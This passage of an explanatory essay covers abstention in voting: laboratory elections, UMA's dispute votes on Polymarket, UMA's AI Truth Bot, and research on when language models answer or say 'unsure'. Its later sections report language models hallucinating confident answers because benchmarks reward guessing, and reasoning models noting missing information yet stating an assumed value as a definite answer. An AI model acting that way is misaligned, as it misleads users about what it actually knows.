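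The ballot's wording therefore affects how much noise uninformed voters add. A third option can also affect this, even though it changes the count no more than an abstention does. India added a "none of the above" option to its ballots after a 2013 Supreme Court decision, and the option mainly brought out people who would otherwise have stayed at home. Researchers found no evidence that it took votes from the candidates, but this is hard to measure outside an experiment.

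### Knowing how little one knows

The experiments made it unusually easy for participants to recognise when they were uninformed. A student could tell from a white ball that she knew nothing, and Morton and Tyran's participants could read their own accuracy off the screen. In real life, voters have to estimate their own accuracy, as a language model must in order to abstain when its confidence is too low.

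An overconfident voter can understand the swing voter's curse and still vote when she shouldn't. If both weaker voters in the opening example believed they were right 90% of the time, they would see no reason to defer to the expert, and the group's accuracy would be 79.2% instead of 90%. An underconfident voter who was right 79% of the time could make the opposite mistake and leave the decision to someone only slightly more accurate.

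This limits what we can conclude about real elections from the laboratory results. The experiments show that many people abstain when they know that they are uninformed and that others with the same interests are informed. The Illinois figures fit that explanation, but nobody told those voters that they were uninformed, whereas laboratory subjects who drew a white ball knew that they were. Some Illinois voters may have abstained because they didn't care about the amendment, and others may have voted on it with more confidence than their knowledge justified.

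### Abstaining under other counting rules

In all of these experiments, the side with more votes won, so an abstention was neutral. If abstentions count as votes against, as in the Bundesrat, an uninformed voter cannot leave the decision to the expert by abstaining.

Suppose the three people in the opening example are voting on a proposal that is equally likely to be good or bad and passes only if a majority of all members vote yes. If the two weaker members abstain, the proposal always fails, even when the expert votes yes, so the group is right only half the time. If all three vote, the group is right 79.2% of the time, so the weaker members should vote.

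Under a turnout quorum like Italy's, an uninformed voter who wants better-informed people to decide should cast a blank ballot, because staying home could help void the vote.

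## The UMA oracle: voting "too early" or "unknown" on prediction markets

Polymarket is a *prediction market*, a website where people bet on questions such as whether a war will end by a certain date. Traders buy Yes or No shares, which pay $1 each if their side wins and nothing otherwise. Polymarket relies on UMA to decide which side won. UMA is an *oracle*, a system that supplies blockchain software with facts about the outside world. If people dispute an outcome, it can go to a vote of UMA token holders. This was still the arrangement in autumn 2026, according to *Whether Is Not When* (2026), a study of Polymarket's prices.

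Besides Yes and No, UMA voters can answer "Unknown", which splits the money evenly, or "Too early", which leaves the bets open. They have no option to abstain, and those who don't vote pay the same penalty as those who back a losing answer. In the laboratory elections, by contrast, uninformed voters could leave the decision to others without penalty.

### From a proposal to a vote

Polymarket sends a question to UMA as soon as it opens the market, often long before anyone can know the answer. Later, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond, typically $750 according to Polymarket's documentation. If nobody challenges the proposal within about two hours, it becomes final. A challenger must post a bond of the same size.

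The first challenge cancels the proposal without a vote, and someone can then propose an answer again. Token holders vote only if this second proposal is also challenged, and they first debate the evidence for a day or two on the chat service Discord. Polymarket says a disputed market takes four to six days in total.

Challenges are rare. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, reconstructed the process from blockchain records and counted 1,604 challenges among 159,447 proposals, or about 1%.

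The vote takes 48 hours, according to Polymarket Guide's *Voting*. In the first 24 hours, voters submit encrypted votes, which they can still change. In the next 24 hours, they reveal them, and unrevealed votes don't count. The secrecy is meant to make each token holder vote independently of the others, according to UMA's *DVM 2.0 FAQ*. A vote's weight is the number of tokens the voter has *staked*, or locked into the voting system. Withdrawing them takes seven days.

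A staker who backs a losing answer or doesn't vote loses 0.1% of their stake, according to *DVM 2.0*, UMA's technical description of the system. The lost tokens go to those who voted for the winning answer, in proportion to their stakes. If 20 million tokens are staked and the holders of 14 million back the winning answer, the holders of the other 6 million lose 6,000 tokens in total. A staker with 1,000 tokens gains about 0.43 of a token for backing the winner and loses 1 token otherwise.

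The bonds work similarly. According to UMA, a challenger receives half of the proposer's bond if the challenge proves right and loses their own bond if it proves wrong.

### What each answer does to the bets

| Answer | Meaning | A Yes share pays | A No share pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | The event did not happen | $0 | $1 |
| Yes | The event happened | $1 | $0 |
| Unknown | Nobody can determine the answer | $0.50 | $0.50 |
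| Too early | Someone proposed an answer too soon | nothing yet | nothing yet |

A vote for "Unknown" counts as a judgment that the question is undecidable, even if the voter is only unsure. UMA's *UMIP 107*, the proposal that introduced this kind of question, reserves the option for cases where "the answer cannot be determined". A voter who picks it because they haven't looked at the evidence is voting to close the market and pay both sides.

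That payment isn't neutral either, because it favours whoever bet on the less popular side. Someone who bought Yes shares at 10 cents gets back five times her money if the result is Unknown, while someone who bought No shares at 90 cents loses 40 cents on each.

"Too early" is a deferral. According to Nechepurenko, it leads to a new request for an answer, whereas Unknown is one of three final payouts. The software for sports bets also has separate codes for the two, according to ChainSecurity's security review, *Polymarket UMASportsOracle Audit*. One is for a question that can't be answered, such as the score of a cancelled game, and the other is for a proposal that came too soon.

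### Judging the proposal and not the event

*UMA Voting* (UMA, 2025), a guide to the "too early" option, gives the example of a basketball game that ends at 10:04 p.m. Someone proposes the winner at 10:03, and someone else challenges the proposal. Everybody knows who won by the time of the vote, but the correct vote is still "too early", even if the proposal named the right team, and the proposer loses the bond. The same applies if a football team is 100 points ahead with ten seconds left. UMA reasons that a proposal should report something that has happened, and anyone who proposes before the end is only predicting it.

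A majority can therefore vote "too early" even when the voters are completely certain about the event. In the IETF, by contrast, a director who defers a document is asking for more time to read it.

The rule treats Yes and No differently. If a market asks whether the price of a cryptocurrency will reach $3,000 this month, Yes can become true on any day, and someone may propose it as soon as it does, but No usually can't become true until the month is over. One exception is a market on whether someone will post between 0 and 25 messages today, where the answer becomes No at the 26th message.

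Polymarket Guide describes "too early" as a "provisional No", because before the deadline it often means the event hasn't happened yet. Voting No instead would end the market and make Yes shares worthless, even if the event happened the next day.

UMA's voters have also approved a premature Yes. One market in March 2025, with about $7 million in trades, was on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with the United States before April. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, report that someone proposed Yes although no qualifying agreement existed. Others challenged the proposal, but the token holders accepted it. According to Liu and colleagues, the market was not yet ready for any answer, which is when voters are meant to choose "too early".

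### 65% of which tokens?

To produce a result, token holders must vote with at least 5 million tokens, and one answer must reach 65%. Until spring 2025 a simple majority was enough. A vote that misses either condition *rolls*, meaning holders vote again in the next round and may change their answers.

Descriptions differ on what the 65% threshold is a percentage of. UMA announced the higher threshold as a level of agreement "among voters", which suggests a share of the votes cast. Polymarket Guide calls it a share of staked tokens in one place and of participating stake in another. The technical description clearly defines it as the percentage of staked tokens that must "vote and agree", so the total includes staked tokens that nobody votes with.

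With 20 million tokens staked, an answer needs 13 million votes, whatever the turnout, so the minimum of 5 million has no effect. The minimum could matter only if people staked fewer than about 7.7 million tokens, because 65% of 7.7 million is 5 million.

As in the German Bundesrat, not voting counts equally against every proposal. Holders of more than 35% of the staked tokens can prevent any result by agreeing on another answer or by not voting. The vote then rolls to another round, and after four rolls UMA's rules allow the question to be deleted. According to Polymarket Guide, no vote has rolled more than three times, and Polymarket can step in if the delay causes problems.

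### Thailand and Cambodia, July 2025

A dispute over a market on the border conflict between Thailand and Cambodia shows how the threshold works. The market depended on whether a qualifying military strike took place before a deadline in July 2025. Two sets of proposals and challenges went to a vote at the same time, and both votes rolled. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution* gives the results of 28 July. In one vote, Yes received 57.8%, "too early" 30.8% and the other answers about 12%. In the other, Yes received 65.2% and "too early" 34.8%.

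| Rule | Yes at 57.8% of votes cast | Yes at 65.2% of votes cast |
|---|---|---|
| More than half of votes cast | passes | passes |
| 65% of votes cast | rolls | passes |
| 65% of staked tokens | rolls | rolls, unless 99.7% of staked tokens voted |

The second column confirms the technical description. The two shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of the votes cast. Yes's 65.2% would have been enough if the 65% threshold applied to votes cast. With the threshold applied to all staked tokens, Yes would have needed a turnout of at least 99.7% (65 ÷ 65.2).

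Fewer than 6% of voters had chosen "too early", but they included some of the largest token holders. If UMA had counted voters instead of tokens, the dispute would have ended in the first round.

After the roll, some users still argued that there was no concrete evidence of a qualifying strike. Others called for Yes because most votes and the market's price already favoured it. On 30 July Yes received 95.89%, "too early" 3.69% and No 0.41%, and the market paid out on Yes. For that result to stand, at least 68% of the staked tokens must have taken part.

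Support for Yes rose by 38 percentage points in two days. New evidence may have persuaded a few voters, but the arguments that Polymarket Guide records were mostly about which answer other voters would choose. Votes are secret only until a round ends, so after the first round everyone could see which answer was ahead, and anyone who stuck with "too early" could expect to lose 0.1% of their stake. The 95.89% is therefore weaker evidence of what voters believed about the strike than the original 57.8%.

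### "Too early" after the deadline

The same dispute led to an argument about what "too early" means. According to Polymarket Guide's *Evolving Use of P4* (P4 is UMA's code for "too early"), a proposal made after a market's deadline can't be too early, even if it's wrong, so voters should choose among Yes, No and Unknown. When the evidence was still ambiguous after the deadline, voters had usually chosen No and occasionally Unknown, but in July 2025 some chose "too early" to keep the market open until better evidence appeared.

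An employee of Risk Labs, the organisation that develops UMA, thought this was appropriate in ambiguous cases. Another participant maintained that the proposer should have waited even though the deadline had passed. The second view has some merit, since battlefield reports can take days to confirm and a payout can't be reversed. Paying 50 cents on each share before better evidence arrives also seems a poor outcome for whichever side was right.

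Opponents replied that people disagree about what is ambiguous. If doubt alone can keep a market open, its deadline no longer means much, and traders who bet on "before the end of July" have in effect bet on something else. One voter suggested using the market's price to measure ambiguity, but a large trader could move the price deliberately. The price had been around 10 cents a few hours before the deadline, and after the challenge it twice jumped to 35 cents and fell back.

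As a compromise, a market could close on time unless someone had credibly reported a qualifying event, in which case it could be extended once for a fixed period. UMA places no such limit on "too early", but the IETF normally lets a director defer a document only once.

The ballot's wording doesn't fully settle the argument. *UMIP 107*, which originally defined "too early", allows it only if the answer cannot be determined and a further condition holds, so doubt alone isn't enough. After a deadline, "unknown" seems to fit better if the evidence will never be clear, while an extension would fit if the evidence is only late.

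A market can rule out evidence that emerges after its deadline, which leaves voters no reason to choose "too early" and wait for proof. In June 2026 traders disputed whether Strategy, a company that holds bitcoin, had sold any by 31 May. It had sold 32 bitcoins by then but disclosed the sale on 1 June. Polymarket added a note that confirmation after the deadline did not count, and 98.6% of the voting power went to No, according to The Block's *Polymarket's UMA vote upholds 'No' outcome on Strategy bitcoin sale market* (2026). Many traders were furious because they had been right about the sale.

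### How many disputes are about timing

In its announcement of the 65% threshold, UMA reported that 98% of proposals went unchallenged and that more than 80% of disputes concerned timing. That leaves about 0.4% of proposals (a fifth of 2%) with a dispute over substance. UMA then mistakenly presented the remaining 99.6% as the share of disputed questions on which voters reached a strong consensus. Nearly all of those proposals were never challenged, so the figure doesn't measure how often voters agree.

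Liu and colleagues examined 3,323 votes held before June 2026:

| Winning answer | Share of votes | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Too early | 53.93% | 1,792 |
| Yes | 24.77% | 823 |
| No | 19.26% | 640 |
| Unknown | 2.05% | 68 |

"Too early" is the most common result here too, but its share is well below 80%. The two figures aren't directly comparable because UMA's figure covers disputes, and a challenge to an early proposal often ends with a new proposal and no vote. The figures also cover different periods, and in August 2025 UMA gave Polymarket a way to limit who may propose.

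UMA's *Improving Oracle Efficiency with Managed Proposers* (2025) explains the change. Polymarket's initial list of approved proposers had 37 addresses, each with at least 20 proposals in three months and an accuracy rate above 95%. Anyone can still challenge a proposal. One aim was to protect newcomers, because some people had encouraged them to propose too soon and then challenged them for profit. With a $750 bond, the challenger would earn $375.

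Over those three months, the approved addresses had made 96% of all proposals and been right 99.7% of the time, compared with 85.8% for everyone else. Everyone else therefore made about two thirds of the mistakes with only 4% of the proposals. The comparison somewhat overstates the approved group's accuracy, because Polymarket selected its members for accuracy in the same period. Still, the gap is so large that the limit probably prevented many early proposals.

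### Why few people vote "unknown"

UMA can't check whether a voter told the truth, so it rewards voters who agree with the result. The economist John Maynard Keynes compared investing to a newspaper contest in which readers win by picking the faces that most other readers pick. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, applies the comparison to votes like UMA's. It adds that the system often works because the truth is a *Schelling point*, an answer people choose without consulting each other because they expect others to choose it.

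The penalties make it possible to calculate what this means for a voter who thinks a question has no determinable answer. Let *q* be the chance that a given answer wins. With 1,000 tokens and the rewards from the earlier example, voting for that answer is worth on average

0.43 × *q* − 1 × (1 − *q*) tokens.

The value of a vote depends only on the answer's chance of winning, not on whether the answer is true. Suppose a voter is sure that the evidence is inconclusive, but gives Yes a 70% chance of winning, No 20% and Unknown 10%. On average, she breaks even if she votes Yes, loses 0.86 of a token if she votes Unknown, which is her honest answer, and loses 1 token if she doesn't vote.

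A voter who expected everyone else to vote Unknown would do best to vote Unknown too. But Unknown is hard to coordinate on, because it is for questions where the truth isn't obvious. The market price is an easier guide, and Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* lists "alignment with market expectations" among the priorities of current voting practice. That makes the process partly circular, since traders who expect a vote are also betting on how the voters will decide.

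More than 2% of disputed questions may therefore have been undecidable, even though only 2% of votes ended in Unknown. Voters may have recognised other questions as undecidable but chosen the answer they expected to win.

The penalty for not voting has a similar effect on unsure voters. A holder who leaves the decision to better-informed voters loses 0.1% of her stake for certain, while a guess might win. The penalty is also the same whether a question asks for a football score or takes hours of reading, so voters have the least reason to research the hardest questions. Liu and colleagues propose larger rewards for difficult questions. In their simulations, a reward of at most about $120 per market would have been enough for 99% of the markets their system accepted, under their central assumptions about the cost of the work.

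### Voters who hold bets

A UMA voter may also have bet on the question she is voting on. Suppose she has staked 100,000 tokens and owns 10,000 Yes shares, which pay $10,000 if the result is Yes, $5,000 if it is Unknown and nothing if it is No. She loses 100 tokens if she votes for a losing answer, so if her vote can turn a No into a Yes, the penalty would deter her only if each token were worth more than $100. "Too early" can also help her, because it delays a No result and gives her time to sell her shares.

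The Wall Street Journal found evidence of such conflicts in blockchain data, as summarised in *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions* (Chepkova, 2026). At least 60% of active UMA voters had direct links to Polymarket accounts, and in about one in five disputes at least one voter had a direct financial stake in the outcome. In most disputes, the ten largest wallets held more than half of the voting power. These figures show that conflicts of interest were common, but not how often they changed a result.

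Large holders are the most likely to be pivotal. According to *SoK*, five wallets controlled 45.6% of the votes in 2025, enough to block any result under the 65% rule, and thirteen controlled more than 65%, enough to impose one.

A prominent voter known as Scout admitted that he regularly voted on markets he had bet on. He told the newspaper that the alternative was "morons with no conflict of interest". People who bet on a question have usually studied it, so he had a point about knowledge. But the case for leaving decisions to experts assumes that they want the same result as everyone else, and an expert who has placed a bet may want a different one.

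UMA's main safeguard is the value of its token, which its designers expect to collapse if voters corrupt the system. The seven-day wait for withdrawals is meant to stop attackers from selling before that happens. Liu and colleagues object that this loss is unrelated to what someone can gain from a particular market, and that it doesn't compensate the traders who were cheated. They propose letting anyone who thinks a vote was wrong post a bond and take it to a separate review, which could confiscate the stakes of those who voted for a false answer.

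The amounts at stake have grown. In June 2026, a $345 million market on peace between the United States and Iran was disputed because the two countries had announced an interim agreement, but the contract required a "permanent" end to hostilities. According to *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026), nine token holders had half the voting power. The following month, *Prediction markets are unreliable truth machines* (Vigna, 2026) reported on a lawsuit alleging that the whole process was open to manipulation.

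### The Truth Bot

Since March 2025 UMA has also run an AI agent, the Optimistic Truth Bot, which picks among the same four answers. *Inside UMA's Optimistic Truth Bot* (UMA, 2025) explains that the bot posts its own recommendation on X after a person has proposed an answer. As of July 2025 it had no power over the bets, so UMA could compare it with human proposers without risking money.

The bot has three layers. A *router* sends each question to a suitable *solver*. One solver writes short programs that fetch prices or sports scores directly from data services, and the other uses the search engine Perplexity to find sources. An *overseer* then checks the answer. If it finds a fault, such as a missing citation or the wrong time zone, it sends the question back with a hint about what to fix. After four failed cycles, the overseer marks the market "too early" and the bot waits five minutes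 before trying again.

"Too early" from the bot can therefore mean either that the event isn't over or that the bot couldn't find the result. Suppose a game ends at 10:04, someone correctly proposes the winner at 10:06, and the bot's source of scores is down. After four failures, the bot reports "too early", an answer that a human voter who checked the clock would reject because the game ended before the proposal.

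The rule is sensible for controlling the bot, because waiting five minutes does almost no harm and a missing score will probably turn up. It would be bad for casting votes, where "too early" means that the proposer acted too soon and should lose the bond. An AI voter on UMA would need a way to report that its search had failed without accusing the proposer, and the ballot has no such option.

The overseer also rejects an answer as unsafe if the market's price implies at least 85% confidence in the opposite answer. This catches errors such as a faulty price feed, but it also stops the bot from contradicting confident traders when they are wrong. If a solver kept returning a correct but unpopular No, the overseer would presumably reject it four times and then report "too early".

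### Five models and 259 disputes

In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) compared five language models' answers with UMA's final results on 259 disputed Polymarket markets that had since closed. They told the models to apply Polymarket's rules and search only for information available before UMA's decision. Each model answered each question three times, and they used its majority answer.

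| Model | Agreement with the final result | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% | 87.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% | 96.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.0% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.4% | 86.1% |

Only four markets separate the first model from the third, so the top three are too close to rank. All five models are also well behind those available at the end of 2026. Wen and colleagues conclude that models could assist with disputes but should not replace human governance. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) proposes panels of models that pass difficult questions on to people.

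A model can agree with UMA and still be wrong. A well-known dispute concerned whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, had worn a suit before July 2025. He had appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and the market resolved to No despite strong protests. If that market was in the sample, a model that called the outfit a suit would have been marked wrong. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many of the 259 markets resolved to Yes and how many to No, so it isn't clear how well a model would have done by always giving the more common answer. They limited the search period only through the prompt, so a model might still have found a later article that gave the result.

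The sample probably includes many easy cases. Wen and colleagues selected markets with at least one challenge, but the token holders vote only after a second challenge. The typical history they print runs from a proposal to a challenge, a new proposal and a final result, with no vote. In such a market, the models were matching a second proposal that nobody had disputed.

The study also can't show whether the models can correctly answer "too early". That answer was the most common result in Liu and colleagues' count of votes, but it never closes a market, so it can't be the final result of any of the 259. A model that correctly classified the first proposal as premature would have had to name the eventual outcome instead.

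Wen and colleagues don't report whether the models could choose Unknown or "too early", how such answers were scored, or how many markets paid out at 50 cents. Their stability figures suggest that the models did sometimes give an answer other than Yes or No. They class GPT-4o as "unstable" on four markets and GPT-4o Search Preview on one, apparently because all three runs gave different answers, which left no majority answer to score. If Yes and No were the only possible answers, at least two of the three runs would have agreed.

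## Language models choosing between an answer and "unsure"

Wen and colleagues compared five language models with UMA's results and counted only matching answers in a model's favour, so answering "unsure" could not improve a model's score. Whether "unsure" is a sensible answer depends on the consequences of a mistake, and a voter who can put a number on her confidence can use an exact rule to decide.

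### The confidence threshold

Suppose a right answer scores 1, "unsure" scores 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where whoever sets the question chooses t between 0 and 1. A voter whose answer has probability *p* of being right can expect to score

*p* − (1 − *p*) × t/(1 − t)

if she gives it. This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than t, so she should answer if her confidence exceeds t and otherwise say "unsure".

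| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 | 0.5 |

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) credits C. K. Chow with the rule of answering only when the probability of being right is above a threshold, t. Chow showed in 1970 that this rule is optimal for a machine that may reject an item instead of classifying it. Some tests express the same rule as a reward, which gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for "unsure", so answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right is above t.

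On a yes-or-no question, a voter's confidence in the likelier side is always at least one half, so she never gains by saying "unsure" if t is 0.5 or less. The rule also requires accurate confidence. At t = 0.75, a voter who believes she is right 80% of the time will answer, expecting to gain 0.2 on average. If she is right only 60% of the time, she will lose 0.6 on average.

A language model's score depends only on its own response, whereas an uninformed voter in the laboratory elections also had to consider when her vote would change the result.

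### When to wait

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and the voter can ask for more time. If she would be right 60% of the time today and 95% of the time tomorrow, waiting raises her expected score by 0.35. She should answer "not now" if she would lose less than that from a day's delay. The general method comes from the theory of the value of information, which Ronald Howard set out in 1966. It compares the best expected score with the new evidence to the best expected score without it.

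With a penalty set by t = 0.75, her best answer today is "unsure", which scores 0, because 60% is below the threshold. Tomorrow she can expect 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80, so waiting is worth 0.80 points.

Evidence has no value to someone if it can't change what she does. Suppose she thinks yes is 60% likely, and tomorrow's report will be right only 55% of the time. If the report favours yes, her confidence in yes rises to about 65%. If it favours no, her confidence falls to about 55%. She answers yes in both cases and is right 60% of the time, the same as if she had answered today. Without a penalty for mistakes, even a short delay isn't worthwhile. By contrast, a five-minute wait had almost no downside for UMA's Truth Bot and could produce a missing score.

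### When to call a question undecidable

If no obtainable evidence would settle the question, waiting has no value and the right answer may be "undecidable". But "undecidable" is also a claim about the question and can be wrong, so a voter should apply the same threshold to it as to yes or no.

In the tenants' dispute over whether the painter finished on time, a tenant who is 80% sure that the contract named no date should answer "undecidable" at a threshold of t = 0.75, provided the ballot counts that answer as right when it is true. If she instead gives yes 30%, no 30% and "undecidable" 40%, none of the three reaches the threshold, so she should say "unsure", or "not now" if she can get hold of the contract easily enough.

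### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues reviewed popular benchmarks in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026) and found that the vast majority mark each answer right or wrong and count "I don't know" as wrong, so a guess can raise a model's score but never lower it. Their earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), compared models to students guessing on a hard exam. A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents with confidence.

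They first explain why models make such errors. A model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of text, and it can't infer a fact such as a birthday from a pattern. If 20% of birthdays appear only once in the training text, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong at this stage. They then explain why later training doesn't remove the errors. Developers choose between models by their accuracy, the share of all questions they answer correctly, and answering "unsure" instead of guessing lowers that share.

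Kalai and colleagues gave four models 4,326 short factual questions. As a check, each model answered every question twice, judged whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they weren't. The researchers then repeated the test with the scoring rule stated in each question.

| Model | Accuracy, no rule stated | With the check | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
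| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy but raised every score when mistakes were penalized. A developer who cared only about accuracy would therefore leave it out, though the experiment doesn't establish that developers have done so for this reason.

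Some tests do penalise mistakes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge, found all but three models more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. The current version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, dates from October 2026. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and is zero when the two are equally common, which corresponds to t = 0.5. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is wrong answers as a share of all questions the model did not answer correctly. The rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon.

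Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, but a net score of only 46. If the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, about 22% of its answers were wrong. That implies a hallucination rate of about 69%. The same arithmetic for Gemini 4 Carbon, with a net score of 54, gives about 59% right and 5% wrong. These shares make it possible to rescore both models with other penalties:

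| Model | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty of 3 (t = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 46 | about 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | about 59 | 54 | about 45 |

Claude Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly and is the better choice if the penalty for a mistake is less than about half a point. Gemini 4 Carbon is better if the penalty is larger. The last column assumes that both models would give the same answers at the higher penalty, although a model that followed the threshold rule would decline to answer more often.

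### Telling a model what a mistake costs

The four models in Kalai and colleagues' experiment abstained more often when the stated threshold rose. But without the consistency check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by abstaining every time.

A model that abstains more often when given a scoring rule may only be reacting to the prompt's wording, not following the rule. Moon designed a study to distinguish the two, using 12 checkpoints (versions saved at three stages of training) from four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each checkpoint answered 500 factual questions with no scoring rule and with stated thresholds of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9. In half of the conditions, the prompt also included the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'."

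The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained. For the last row, a program applied the threshold for them. It asked each checkpoint whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to convert the reply into a probability, and submitted the answer only if that probability exceeded t.

| | No rule stated | t = 0.5 | t = 0.75 | t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
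| Rule only | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Program applies the threshold | – | 54% | 83% | 96% |

Adding one line about the format raised abstention by about 70 percentage points, while changing the threshold made almost no difference. Without the line, a stricter threshold slightly lowered abstention. The wording of the rule also mattered, as two paraphrases produced abstention rates of 35% and 10% at a threshold of 0.75.

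The checkpoints also made some inconsistent individual decisions. On average, they declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a higher one, and one checkpoint did this on 40% of questions. These reversals are inconsistent if a model's confidence stays the same. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might itself change a model's confidence, which would make the reversals less irrational.

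Poor knowledge of their own accuracy can't fully explain why the checkpoints failed to follow the threshold. In another test, the prompt gave them the probability that an answer was correct, so they only had to compare it with the threshold. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, they averaged 0.037. They scored 0.18 when the prompt gave the numbers without any question or answer. Including an actual answer apparently interfered with the comparison.

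Applying the threshold outside the model worked better at t = 0.5, but it depended on suitable data. When Moon set up the conversion on one collection of questions and used it on another with more obscure facts, the result at t = 0.75 was worse than always abstaining. Training also had mixed results. One model trained on four stated thresholds answered 64% of questions at t = 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75, roughly as the rule requires. But asking it to reply in a few words brought its answer rate back to 93%.

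In eight other open models, with up to 32 billion parameters, the threshold also had little effect once the prompt offered "I abstain". None of these is a leading commercial model, and the leading models that Kalai and colleagues tested responded more to the stakes. For a vote, this means an abstention rate can't be interpreted without knowing the exact wording of the ballot.

### Adding "Unknown" to the ballot

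In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three small commercial models 1,000 logic puzzles, each with premises and a conclusion that was either true or false. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, with rates from 15% to 69% depending on the model and the set of puzzles. Their accuracy fell by an average of 19.8 percentage points.

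They then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word. Models chose "Cerulean" or "Triangular" almost as often as "Unknown", and one wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

The researchers tested whether the models could have answered by removing the extra option and repeating the puzzles on which models had chosen it. The models were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Ling and colleagues conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability. But a model that knew the answers to 32% of these puzzles and guessed on the rest would also be right 66% of the time. Under the confidence rule, abstaining on a puzzle with a 66% chance of success is a mistake at t = 0.5 but correct at t = 0.75. The prompt stated no penalty for wrong answers, so it did not indicate which threshold to use.

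Other results also support the bias explanation. In about 41% of the abstentions, the model's written reasoning had reached the right conclusion before it answered "Unknown". Difficulty can't be the only cause, because on a set of four-option reasoning questions, the models chose an added "Unknown" option at most 7.4% of the time, even though they were right only 51% to 73% of the time.

The difference may lie in what "Unknown" means in each test. In the logic puzzle collections, it is the correct label when the premises don't settle the conclusion. A model that fails to find a proof may therefore treat the puzzle as undecidable, which would be a wrong answer rather than an unsure one. The models' explanations fit this reading. When asked whether they had abstained because of their own limits or because the puzzle had no answer, they gave the second reason at least 94.6% of the time. A four-option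 exam question nearly always has an answer, so "Unknown" is less plausible there.

A ballot for models could offer "I can't tell" and "nobody could tell" as separate options, so neither the model nor the researcher would have to work out later which one an abstention meant.

### How people respond to the same offer

People also avoid taking a side when given the option, as Scottish mock jurors did with the "not proven" verdict and uninformed voters in laboratory experiments did with the nil vote.

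Since the 1970s, survey researchers have studied the effect of offering an explicit "no opinion" option by giving random halves of a sample different versions of a question. In such experiments, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that the option typically drew around an additional fifth of respondents. So a large rise in "Unknown" answers is not unique to language models, although opinion surveys have no right answers to judge it against.

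Robert Luskin and John Bullock reported in 2011 on surveys of political knowledge, where questions have right answers. When interviewers discouraged "don't know" on multiple-choice questions, people gave many more right answers, but mainly through lucky guesses. Much of the 66% in Ling and colleagues' repeated puzzles could also be luck.

### Questions that have no answer

Language models too often answer questions that can't be answered as written. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 collections of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model should decline to answer. One of these is how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram, without the dog's weight.

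The benchmark distinguishes six reasons to decline, and they call for different answers on a ballot:

| Reason to decline | Suitable third answer |
|---|---|
| Nobody knows the answer | undecidable, at least for now |
| The question rests on a false premise | undecidable as worded |
| The answer depends on personal views | undecidable as worded |
| The context lacks a necessary detail | not now, if someone can supply it |
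| The asker's intention is unclear | not now, until the asker explains |
| The answer may have changed since the model's training | unsure |

The benchmark counts any of these as an abstention, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify which kind of doubt applies. The 20 models it covers are much less capable than those of late 2026. They did best on questions with no known answer and had trouble with the other kinds. Larger models did barely better than smaller ones.

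Two reasoning models, which are trained to write out their thinking before they answer, abstained 24% less on average than the versions without that training. They often wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then filled in an assumed value and gave a definite answer.

Li and Gu (2026), in *AbstentionOPSD*, found that this habit is easy to change. They tested the small reasoning model Qwen3-4B on 744 questions in mathematics, history and science, some with essential information removed. They gave the model a two-sentence instruction to answer if the information was sufficient and otherwise to abstain. They then trained it to behave the same way without the instruction, using a single puzzle that asked for the price of a phone call but omitted the initial rate.

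| Qwen3-4B | Unanswerable questions handled correctly | Answerable questions answered correctly | Answerable questions wrongly declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 47.0% | 90.6% | 0.0% |
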